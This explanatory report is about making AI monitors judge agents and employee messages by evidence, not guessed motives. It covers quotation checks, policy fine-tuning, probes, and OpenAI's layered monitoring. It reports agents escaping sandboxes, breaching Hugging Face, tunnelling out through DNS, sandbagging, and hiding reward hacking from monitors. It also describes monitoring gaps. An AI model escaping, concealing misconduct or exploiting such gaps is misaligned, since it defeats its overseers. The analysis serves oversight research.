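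How much this catches depends on the model. In *VetScore* (2026), Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues had six models answer questions from veterinary practice and copy an excerpt from a source for each claim. The excerpts matched the cited lines exactly 93% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 42% of the time for Mistral Small 4, and over 14% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts were at least partly made up.

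About 11% of Claude Opus 4.6's excerpts failed the exact-match test, but nearly all of those differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. Kartáč and colleagues sorted the failures with another language model, which was right about 89% of the time on a sample they checked by hand. For a monitor, a match that ignores differences in spacing and punctuation would avoid rejecting sound findings. Paraphrases should probably still fail, because a monitor can add a motive when it rewords a message.

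A real quotation may still not support the finding next to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to an LLM judge that the researchers had validated against people. GPT-5-mini, the best of the 14 models, reached 78.3%.

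For most claims that lacked full support, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model added the rest. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the models had mostly quoted too little rather than made up medical claims. A monitor that writes "The agent leaked salary data under cover of a routine clean-up" and quotes the email tool call also supports only part of its claim, but further searching would not help, because no passage shows that the clean-up was a cover.

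Sometimes the quotation has nothing to do with the finding. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system in which two models propose findings with quotations, code checks that the quotations exist, and a third model, the auditor, reads each quotation. In one test they withheld the relevant evidence and supplied only passages written for other claims. One claim was that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals. One of the passages said that an unrelated story came from a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the system declared the claim false. With a small Qwen model in every role, the system reached a verdict on 38 of 300 claims in this test, although it should have had no relevant evidence for any of them.

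A monitor could make the same mistake by quoting the employee's line "I should have got that job" as evidence of a leak. The code accepts the quote because the line is in the record, but the monitor has still drawn from it the unsupported inference the operator wanted to prevent.

Pavlíček and colleagues partly remedy this by hiding from the auditor what the quotation is supposed to prove. On claims supplied with the relevant evidence, the small Qwen model's proposers put forward 388 findings. The auditor, running on the same model, judged that 129 of the quotations neither supported nor refuted the claim, and the system dropped them. With those gone, the system was right on 78% of the claims it decided, only slightly better than the 75% the same model achieved alone, and it declined to decide on 132 of the 300 claims. That many abstentions would be a serious problem for software that has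 to allow or block an action immediately, but a reviewer of staff messages might accept them.

Writing out the evidence doesn't ensure that a judge follows it either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence on both sides of a claim before ruling. In most cases where a judge wrongly ruled for one side, it had already listed the evidence against that verdict.

None of these studies tested monitors, and chat logs, unlike medical guidelines, are not written to be quoted. Still, the studies suggest that requiring quotations lets an operator trust that the quoted evidence is real and lets a human reviewer quickly see whether it supports the accusation. A form with no field for motives also keeps speculation about them out of the written record, though such speculation may still affect the monitor's verdict.

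### When a model writes the record

Structured input keeps inferences away from the monitor only if the fields are filled in without inference. In the salary file record, code can fill in which tool the agent used, whether the address is outside the company, and the name and size of the attachment. It can't easily fill in what the request authorised. If a language model fills in that part, it may write "Purpose: covert transfer of salary data". The leak would then count as explicit content under the monitor's own standard, so an instruction to judge only what the record shows would allow the inference instead of excluding it.

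The prompts in *Paranoid Monitors* show how easily this can happen. Three of the four ledgers end with the first model's pass or fail. The second model's prompt tells it to trust the ledger, and its scoring guide gives a pass a score of 1 and a fail a score of at least 4 in most cases. Much of the judging has therefore happened before the judge reads anything. Suppose that the second model always gave 1 for a pass and 4 for a fail, and that the first model was right about 75% of harmful and 75% of harmless records. The gap would be

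$$(0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1) - (0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 4) = 3.25 - 1.75 = 1.5$$

The gap could therefore be 1.5 even if the first model is wrong a quarter of the time, and the second model could not detect those errors.

The scoring guide also calls for lower scores for apparent accidents and higher scores for deliberate violations, so the second model still has to infer intent, but from a few fields instead of the whole transcript.

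The fourth ledger left out the verdict and held only a category, a count and a list of payments. But Yang and colleagues found that with such neutral wording, the second model sometimes failed to recognise a harmful pattern and gave it a lower score. A summariser that adds no interpretation may also leave out what made the case suspicious.

A wrong conclusion from an earlier stage is hard to undo later. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to relabel 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when a note gave the earlier label. With a warning to disregard the note, it corrected 29.7% without the label and 22.5% with it. The warning raised both rates, but GPT-4.1 still made about a quarter fewer corrections when it saw the label. The note also said that this was a second attempt, so the label may not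 explain the whole difference.

An operator can reduce the risk by having code fill in every field it can and having the language model copy passages into the others instead of describing them. Code can then check the copies against the source, but it can't check for omissions. A summariser that inferred theft could copy every line about the lost promotion and leave out the note about the payroll firm, and every quotation would still pass.

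The paired-cue test is useful here because a language model's summary, unlike deletion by code, is not guaranteed to remove the complaint's influence. The evaluator can run the summariser on the same record with and without the complaint and compare the two ledgers before any monitor reads them. If they match across repeated runs, the complaint cannot affect the verdict. If the "purpose" field changes from "not stated" to "retaliation", the evaluator knows that the inference came from the summariser and had nothing to do with the monitor's instruction.

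## Can fine-tuning make a monitor keep to a written policy?

Fine-tuning can make a model follow a written policy much more closely, even when the policy contradicts what the model would otherwise decide. The clearest evidence comes from models that screen images, but these models still do worse on policies they weren't trained on. None of the studies trained a monitor to disregard signs of motive, though an operator could adapt one of their methods to do so.

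A model may apply its own notion of harm instead of the policy's even when it has instructions and trimmed records, and training addresses this problem. To test this, Piao, Yan and colleagues had people label the same images under five policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). The most permissive policy allows every image in the test, and the strictest forbids even a picture of a couple embracing.

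Under the policy that allows all the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images as well as text, judged only 47% of them correctly. QwenGuard-7B, a model fine-tuned to screen images, judged 16% correctly. Another policy allowed guns in museum exhibits, but QwenGuard rejected a photograph of an old revolver on display, citing firearms as a violation.

Training on a single policy can make this worse. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the most permissive policy, it labeled every image safe and scored zero under the other four policies. Reinforcement learning on the same policy avoided that collapse but raised accuracy under that policy only from 47% to 50%. A monitor trained on one company's approved verdicts could similarly learn that company's habits rather than how to apply a written policy.

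### The same image under different rules

One way to check whether a monitor follows its policy is to change the policy and nothing else. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for images with a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench. Its 2,000 test items use only 265 images, so each image appears with seven or eight different prompts on average. For example, a policy for medical education may permit nudity that a policy for a family platform blocks. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk. The model must either pass the image or name the type of risk whose policy the image breaks.

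Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. Song and colleagues took the majority vote on each fact, then used code to apply the policies' rules and produce the labels. If two prompts with the same image have different correct answers, the policy must be the reason.

They report two scores. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of violations that the model catches:

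$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that ignores the policy can still have a high F1. About half of the benchmark's items are violations, so a model that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 50% and an F1 of about 67 out of 100.

A high Policy Shift Score (PSS) is harder to get this way. The score uses pairs of prompts that have the same image and type of risk but different correct answers, and a pair counts only if the model gets both right. Song and colleagues calculate the share of correct pairs for each combination of image and risk, then average the shares. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so it always gets one wrong and scores 0.

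Most existing models came close to that. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which specialises in screening images, had an F1 of 59.2 but a PSS of only 3.2. Large commercial models had higher PSS. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6.

### Training on boundary pairs

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5-VL models to follow whichever policies the prompt contains. They did it in three steps:

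1. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples, each with an image, seven policies and the right answer. The training code shuffled the order and names of the policies, so that a model couldn't learn, for instance, that the third policy is always about weapons.
2. They built boundary pairs from a separate set of policies. In each pair, the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it.
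3. They trained the models on these pairs, rewarding the right answer to each prompt and also penalising any pair where the two scores were too close together.

The penalty in the last step is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the prompt whose policy blocks the image, $q^-$ is the prompt whose policy permits it, and *s* is the model's score for answering "unsafe". The margin *m* is the smallest gap between the two scores that avoids a penalty. If the margin is 1 and the model scores the image 3.0 under the blocking policy and 2.8 under the permitting one, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8. The image is the same in both prompts, so the model can widen the gap only by using the text of the policies.

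| Model | F1, familiar policies | F1, new policies | PSS, familiar policies | PSS, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| The same model after training | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| The same model after training | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's F1 from 20.6 to 76.9 and its PSS from 4.8 to 72.1, averaged over familiar and new policies. The training also taught the model the required answer format, which may account for some of the gain.

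After training, the 3B model's F1 on new policies fell, but its PSS rose a great deal and its accuracy rose modestly, from only 51.7% to 61.1%. Its scores before training look like those of a model that flags most images, which raises F1.

New policies remain difficult for the 7B model too. It judged 86.3% of items correctly under familiar policies, close to the 88% that people achieved, but only 69.9% under new ones, where people reached 90%. Gemini 3 Flash, without this training, judged 78.3% of the new-policy items correctly, though its PSS on them was lower than the trained 7B model's. The new policies cover the same seven types of risk as the familiar ones, so a policy on a different type of risk might be harder.

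The boundary pairs raised the 7B model's PSS on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. They changed little for the 3B model. When Song and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same examples without the pair penalty, its average F1 was 59.2, lower than the 72.9 it had reached before seeing any pairs. So the benefit came from comparing the two prompts rather than from the extra data.

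All of this evidence concerns single images. A monitor of agents or staff messages has to find the relevant facts in a long record, and some of those facts, such as what a request authorises, are matters of judgement.

### Pairs that differ only in a cue about motive

Boundary pairs teach a model to change its verdict when the policy changes. To train a monitor not to infer intent, an operator would also need pairs that teach it to keep its verdict when only an irrelevant cue changes. The two records in each pair would differ only in a cue such as the complaint about the lost promotion, as in the paired-cue test, and both would get the same label. Song and colleagues did not test such pairs.

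The penalty for such a pair could be the difference between the monitor's two scores:

$$L_{\text{cue}} = \left| s(x + c) - s(x) \right|$$

Here *x* is the record, *c* is the cue and *s* is the suspicion score. A monitor that gave every record a score of 50 would incur no penalty, so the training would also have to reward correct verdicts. The pairs should include both harmful and harmless records, because if the complaint appeared only in harmless ones, the monitor could learn to treat complaints as a sign of innocence.

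Training only on pairs with equal labels would create another problem, because the monitor might learn to ignore everything people say about their purposes. The operator would need a mixture:

| What changes between the two records | Labels |
|---|---|
| The employee complains about a lost promotion, which the policy doesn't mention | The same |
| The policy now allows salary files to go to this outside firm | Different |
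| A teenager who asks where to buy Benadryl adds "to try the challenge", which the policy forbids | Different |

The monitor might still learn to ignore only complaints about promotions. The operator should therefore leave some kinds of cue, such as debts or a quarrel with a manager, out of the training data and use them in the paired-cue test afterwards. A good result on the cues from the training data would be weak evidence that the monitor ignores other kinds.

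### Contradictory policies for text

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to train CoPE, a text classifier. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to read a policy and a piece of text and answer 0 or 1. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and then four stricter or looser versions of each. For some areas they also made variants that changed only a definition, for example by removing one group from those protected by a hate-speech policy.

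This produced about 15 to 25 policies for such an area, all applied to the same texts. A text might break some of these policies and comply with others, so the model has to use the policy and can't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

On policies and texts held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91 for hate speech, against 87 for GPT-4o, and 90 for toxic speech, against 75. The two models tied at 88 on self-harm, and at 84 on a hate-speech benchmark that other researchers built. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the lead researchers work for Zentropi, the company that released CoPE. The researchers didn't report a measure like the PSS, so it is unclear how often CoPE changes its verdict correctly when only the policy changes.

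Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that would require "inferring the intentions of authors". They wanted policies that independent readers would apply in nearly the same way, and judgements about intent make that difficult. They removed intent from the policy, as *AgentDecept* did, instead of training the model not to infer it. CoPE's results therefore don't show how it would handle records that might lead it to guess at a motive.

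Its lowest F1 was for harassment, at 73. People often disagree about whether a message is harassment because they disagree about what the writer meant, which may be one reason for the low score. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the task.

### Models trained to read any policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models learned to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on them compares several models on an internal test in which each prompt contains more than one policy:

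| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1% |

A model gets credit for a text only if its labels are right under every policy in the prompt, so one mistake costs the whole item. If a prompt contained seven policies, and a model was right about each 90% of the time with independent errors, its multi-policy accuracy would be

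$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%$$

An accuracy of 46.3% therefore doesn't mean the model is usually wrong about a single policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each prompt contained, so readers can't work out the accuracy per policy.

The best evidence that the training helps is that gpt-oss-120b, the same model without it, scored 13.8 points lower. The lead over gpt-5-thinking is only 3.1 points. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries that OpenAI tested with one short policy, the training raised the larger model's F1 only from 76.7 to 79.3. Training of this kind may help most when a model has to distinguish between several policies.

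Policy training may also make a model less able to resist user messages that contradict its system message. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and a user message tries to make it say so anyway. The smaller model resisted 63.9% of the time before the policy training and 51.2% after it, and the larger model's rate fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. OpenAI doesn't know why. These were chat tests, and the company doesn't intend the models to be used for chat. The result may still matter for monitors, because a developer puts the record in the user message, and a record can contain planted instructions to the monitor.

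In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models on a wider range of rules, including business rules such as "Do not give discounts". Users can write their own policies for the finished models, but the training policies were mostly synthetic. The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 policies. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on conversations that followed or broke the policies, mixed with older safety data, and then applied reinforcement learning.

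The test had 543 examples, and none of their rules appeared in the training data. DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1.

In a comparison using the smaller Qwen3-4B, training on the older safety data alone raised F1 on this test from 26.7 to 33.3, while training on the varied policies alone raised it to 75.4. Learning to recognise harm did little to help the model follow unfamiliar rules. Similarly, an operator who fine-tunes a monitor on many examples of data theft might make it better at detecting theft but no better at applying a policy.

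Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, object that many of DynaGuard's test rules, such as "Never use emojis", have little to do with safety. Their own benchmark has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of roughly 20 rules each, and a model must name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 did best, but its success rate depended heavily on the kind of policy:

- With rules that the model could apply one at a time, it named the right set in 54.0% of cases.
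- When exceptions and conditions linked the rules, it succeeded in 35.3% of cases.
- When the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the prompt, it succeeded in 12.9%.

The test included five guard models that accept custom policies, and none beat GPT-5.5. They may be much smaller, but specialised training evidently hasn't solved the problem. Models did worse with invented concepts, which suggests they rely partly on familiar meanings. An operator who defines "leak" in an unusual way should expect a similar drop.

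Some of the rules are distractors. They relate to the conversation's topic, but nobody in the conversation has broken them. A model that flags one has matched the topic without finding evidence of a violation, like a monitor that sees a salary spreadsheet and reports theft.

### Whose readings the monitor learns

Fine-tuning teaches a monitor to reproduce its training labels, including any guesses about intent in them. If reviewers marked emails as leaks more often when the sender had complained about a promotion, the monitor would learn to do the same, and this would count as accuracy on a test labeled by those reviewers.

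The labels in these studies come mostly from language models. For CoPE, a tool built on GPT-4 labelled each text twice, once under the policy and once under a reworded copy. People reviewed only the texts where the two labels differed, and revised the policy until the labels nearly always matched. This is a good way to find unclear wording. But if the tool inferred hostility from a harmless post both times, the labels matched, so nobody reviewed the post.

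Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time. Three people then checked 743 of the training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. This agreement is reassuring for rules about discounts and emojis, but it would be less reassuring for rules about motives, because a person and a model can make the same unsupported inference.

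Cue pairs partly solve the problem. A reviewer labels the record without the complaint, and code copies that label to the version that includes it. The complaint then can't influence the label, but the reviewer may still guess at a motive from the rest of the record.

Labellers also need an acceptable answer for questions that the record can't settle. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 394,000 examples, each a question about a text with the answer yes, no or N/A. N/A means either that the question doesn't apply or that the record doesn't contain the answer. The researchers focused on questions specific enough for a human auditor to answer from the record alone.

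The question "Did the employee mean to leak the salaries?" would be labeled N/A for the salary file, and a monitor fine-tuned on many such labels might learn to give that answer itself. N/A can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the record can't answer it. An operator would probably want a separate label for each, since a question that doesn't apply needs no action, while one the record can't answer may need a human reviewer.

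Pitis and colleagues found that this broad training helped most when a new task had few examples. With plenty of examples, ordinary fine-tuning on the task did just as well. Language models again supplied the labels, which matched the majority of three human annotators on 88.4% of 69 items in a small audit.

### Better verdicts, unconstrained reasoning

A monitor's verdicts can improve without any change in how it reasons about motives. OpenAI leaves the reasoning traces of its gpt-oss-safeguard models unrestricted, so the models can speculate about people there even when their verdicts follow the policy.

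CoPE and the PolicyShiftGuard models don't write out any reasoning that an operator could read. CoPE answers with a single token, and the PolicyShiftGuard models usually use no more than five. Song and colleagues also trained PolicyShiftGuard versions that reason before they answer, but these did worse. The 7B model's average F1 was 64.6 with reasoning and 76.9 without it. An operator who chose the more accurate version could find out whether a cue affects its verdicts only by comparing verdicts with and without the cue.

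Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own reasoning traces, which they had rewritten to follow the instructions that the model had broken. They used code for simple changes, such as capital letters and commas, and GPT-4o to translate or shorten traces when the instruction concerned language or length.

| Training | Traces that followed the instruction | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
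| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| 715 further examples | 44% | 68% |

The gains were uneven. After the shorter training, compliance rose from 0 to 35% for capital letters but only from 0 to 9% for JSON, and it fell for word limits. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since the training and test questions came from different sources. They call the method promising but don't claim that it solves the problem.

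The same method could teach a monitor to conceal its inferences about intent. An operator would take a trace that speculates about revenge, delete the speculation and train the monitor on what remains. If the suspicion of revenge had raised the original score and the operator left that score in place, the monitor would learn to give the higher score without mentioning revenge. To avoid this, the operator could run the monitor on the same record without the cue that prompted the speculation, and train only on examples where the verdict stays the same.

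## What does a separate classifier add?

A separate classifier is fast enough to screen traffic that a reasoning monitor would take too long to read, and it returns only a number, so it can't write an accusation. But that number can still depend on a sender's grievance, and the classifier gives no written explanation for an auditor to check. It is therefore better suited to choosing cases for examination than to deciding them. OpenAI monitors some of its own agents this way. Probes that need little compute pick out activity for review, and later stages gather evidence before they alert anyone.

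### From labelled examples to a score

A simple trained classifier turns the record into a list of numbers, *h*, such as counts of certain words. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. If the total for the salary email came to 2, *p* would be 0.88. Training uses labeled records to adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is high for violations and low for harmless cases. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

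An activation probe can use the same formula, but its *h* is a model's internal activity. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual recipe, which is to take a labelled dataset and train a logistic regression classifier on the activity in one layer of the model. (A layer is one of the successive steps in which a model processes text.)

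An operator who monitors an agent can probe the agent's internal activity while it works. The agent produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. An employee's email has no internal activity, so a language model would have to read it first, and the probe would then pick up how that model represents the email.

Neither kind of classifier produces written reasoning or accepts a policy or instruction in words. To stop a classifier from responding to grievances, the operator has to change its labels or inputs and retrain it.

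Tillman and Mossing also studied prompted probing, a hybrid in which the operator asks the model a question about the text and a probe reads the model's resulting internal activity. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, a post about the same work, reports that this did better than either asking the model or probing it alone. It needed few labelled examples but more computing. The operator's question could include an instruction not to guess at motives. The instruction would then affect the score only by changing the model's internal activity, and the operator would have to test whether it did so.

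### Can a classifier infer too much about intent?

A classifier can over-infer intent even though it outputs only a score, such as 0.88, and has no way to express a motive. It learns its labellers' guesses about intent, just as a fine-tuned monitor does.

Suppose that 10% of emails to outside addresses are leaks, whether or not the sender has complained about a lost promotion. Reviewers label 10% of the emails from other senders as leaks, but 30% of the emails from people who complained, because they treat the complaint as a motive. A classifier that knows only whether the sender complained would learn the weight

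$$w = \ln\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9} \approx 1.35$$

This multiplies the odds of a leak by almost four, and nothing in the number 1.35 shows that it came from a guess.

Correct labels don't entirely prevent this. If the people who leaked files really had complained more often than others, the classifier would raise the score of everyone who complains, including people who sent their files to the right place. That might even make the classifier more accurate on average. But a complaint isn't evidence that a particular email went to someone who shouldn't have it, which is all the policy covers.

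A probe can also respond to what a model is reading about instead of what the model is trying to do. Wu and Shi's probes detected malice when a story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm a colleague, although the malice was the character's and not the model's. A probe for malice in an agent might respond because the agent has just read an angry message from an employee.

A model's internal activity also contains information about people that no one put directly into the record. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs of users' gender and occupation in this activity when the model could infer them from context. A probe trained on biased labels could use those signs even if the operator removed both facts from the input.

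Some classifiers are supposed to judge intent. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post connected with work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses classifiers that decide whether an agent attempted something it knew broke its developer's rules, so they have to infer what the agent knew. The post argues that "intentionally misaligned" is too fuzzy a concept to survive testing by a red team, a group that searches for a system's weaknesses. A red team could find many cases where the right label is open to dispute, and training on more examples would not settle them.

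SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for narrow elements in a model's activity, such as "create content" or "personal information", rather than broad labels such as "cybercrime". GAVEL combines these elements with written logical rules to detect threats such as phishing. According to SC Media, it can detect malicious intent even when an attacker rewords a prompt to get past content filters.

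"Malicious intent" seems too strong a description of what a GAVEL rule detects. In the salary file example, the elements for sending a message and for personal information could be active whether the agent was leaking the file or sending it to the payroll firm. The rule would detect that combination, and whoever wrote the rule would supply the claim about intent. But GAVEL should be easier to audit than a single probe, since a reviewer could see which elements triggered a rule.

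Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer another way to examine a model's internal activity, which is a list of numbers that people can't otherwise interpret. They trained one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this helped them find cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so.

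An auditor could use such descriptions to look for traces of a grievance in a flagged case. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee faithful descriptions. Even a faithful description would show only what the activity contains, not which part raised the probe's score.

The paired-cue test avoids this problem because it needs no explanation. For a linear probe, the effect of a cue on the total before it becomes a probability is

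$$w \cdot \big[h(x + c) - h(x)\big]$$

where *x* is the record and *c* is the cue. The evaluator should replay the same recorded session with and without the complaint. If the agent did the task again each time, it might act differently after reading the complaint, and a higher score could then reflect what the agent did.

### Accuracy and cost

A trained classifier can be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the difference. Few employers have tens of thousands of labelled cases about salary files, and a change in the policy could make many of the old labels wrong. Trained classifiers are much better suited to a stable policy that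 applies to huge numbers of posts.

The evidence on probes is mixed. *Rogue AI agents*, a post about monitoring, describes AISI's research on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes for deception did well, while a prompted monitor that read only the model's text got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments, the probes also did worse on larger models, harder tasks and models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

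Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals, is more optimistic in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and that probes can detect it in real time. Such a signal could be very useful to a monitor, but it doesn't by itself show that the model meant to cheat, despite the title's claim that models know.

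The cost advantage of probes is easier to establish. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, notes that checking every query with an LLM classifier as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of running that model. Probes add almost nothing to that cost. The review describes similar designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which probes screen all traffic and LLM classifiers read only what the probes flag.

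Anthropic also screens conversations by prompting Claude to write a short assessment after it answers a user. The assessment can include the type of harm, its priority and the reason for the flag. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

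The 78% and 94% are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure agreement with another classifier, which may make the same mistakes. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct, even at a 1% false-positive rate.

Anthropic uses the assessments to choose conversations for further investigation, not to block anything. Errors at this rate are tolerable for this purpose, as long as someone examines the flagged conversations before drawing conclusions about the users.

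### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, an expensive model, was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning, and the more serious cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of that model and rebuilt its safeguards, partly around monitoring the whole course of an agent's work.

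Neither a classifier nor an instruction can help with activity that nobody sends to the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

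OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out an expanded system with four layers. Combined with the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit, it works as follows:

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The agent's internal activity | Send activity to the reviewer |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Send suspicious cases to an investigator |
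| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history, the purpose of the evaluation, and the results of code it runs in isolation | Reconstruct events, and alert people directly if the workload skips the last layer |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, other system data and earlier incidents | Decide whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

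The random sample is better for estimating what the probes miss than for catching it. If the reviewer finds ten violations in the sample, the probes probably missed about 200 in total, and more if the reviewer overlooked some too. But if a new kind of misconduct gets past the probes only three times, the chance that all three cases also escape the sample is

$$0.95^3 \approx 86\%$$

Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the probes. NDTV Profit reports that reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, go straight to the model-based reviewer. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity but doesn't explain further. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

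Security investigators look for cases that need intervention, such as an agent that has left its sandbox or entered a system without authorisation. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves more research, even if it poses no immediate danger. Security investigators can act before anyone knows why an agent escaped, because they have to stop it whatever its intent.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they accessed outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

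These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, so its staff already knew what had gone wrong. A test on an incident the designers hadn't studied would be more convincing.

A live case from September comes closer to that. An agent in a training run used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to OpenAI, its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But neither case can show how often the system misses incidents or raises false alarms.

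OpenAI has also seen agents exploit their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. It doesn't lower an agent's reward when a monitor flags a training sample, because that could teach the agent to conceal more. Concealment is also a good reason to compare an agent's account with network logs, which may record a connection the agent never mentioned.

### Selecting cases before explaining them

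Except for traffic that skips the probes, this arrangement separates two jobs that a single prompted monitor does at once. A first stage that uses little compute selects cases for closer review, and a later stage determines what happened. OpenAI's LASER method, described on its alignment research blog, similarly combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety evaluations. OpenAI has also long used smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal Safety Reasoner processes.

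In the salary file example, a probe might flag the email without giving a reason. The reviewer would check the email against the employee's request and find that it wasn't authorised. An investigator could then trace where the outside address came from, which might show whether the agent was overeager, mistaken or misled by planted text.

If the investigator finds no sign of these, it still hasn't shown that the agent wanted to leak the file. It should report that the email was unauthorised and the intent is unknown. An operator can block the email long before this investigation ends.

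The separation isn't complete in OpenAI's system, because the model-based reviewer already looks for deception, and deciding that an agent was deceptive usually involves judging its intent. An investigator who receives a case the reviewer has labelled "deception" may keep that label even when the evidence is weak, as GPT-4.1 did with many of the wrong labels in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. The operator could instead leave out the label and pass on only the record and the location of the suspicious action.

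Flags can also be useful before anyone investigates individual cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across the steps of a training run to spot new behaviours. Researchers can use a sudden rise in flags to decide where to look, without having to conclude what any agent intended.

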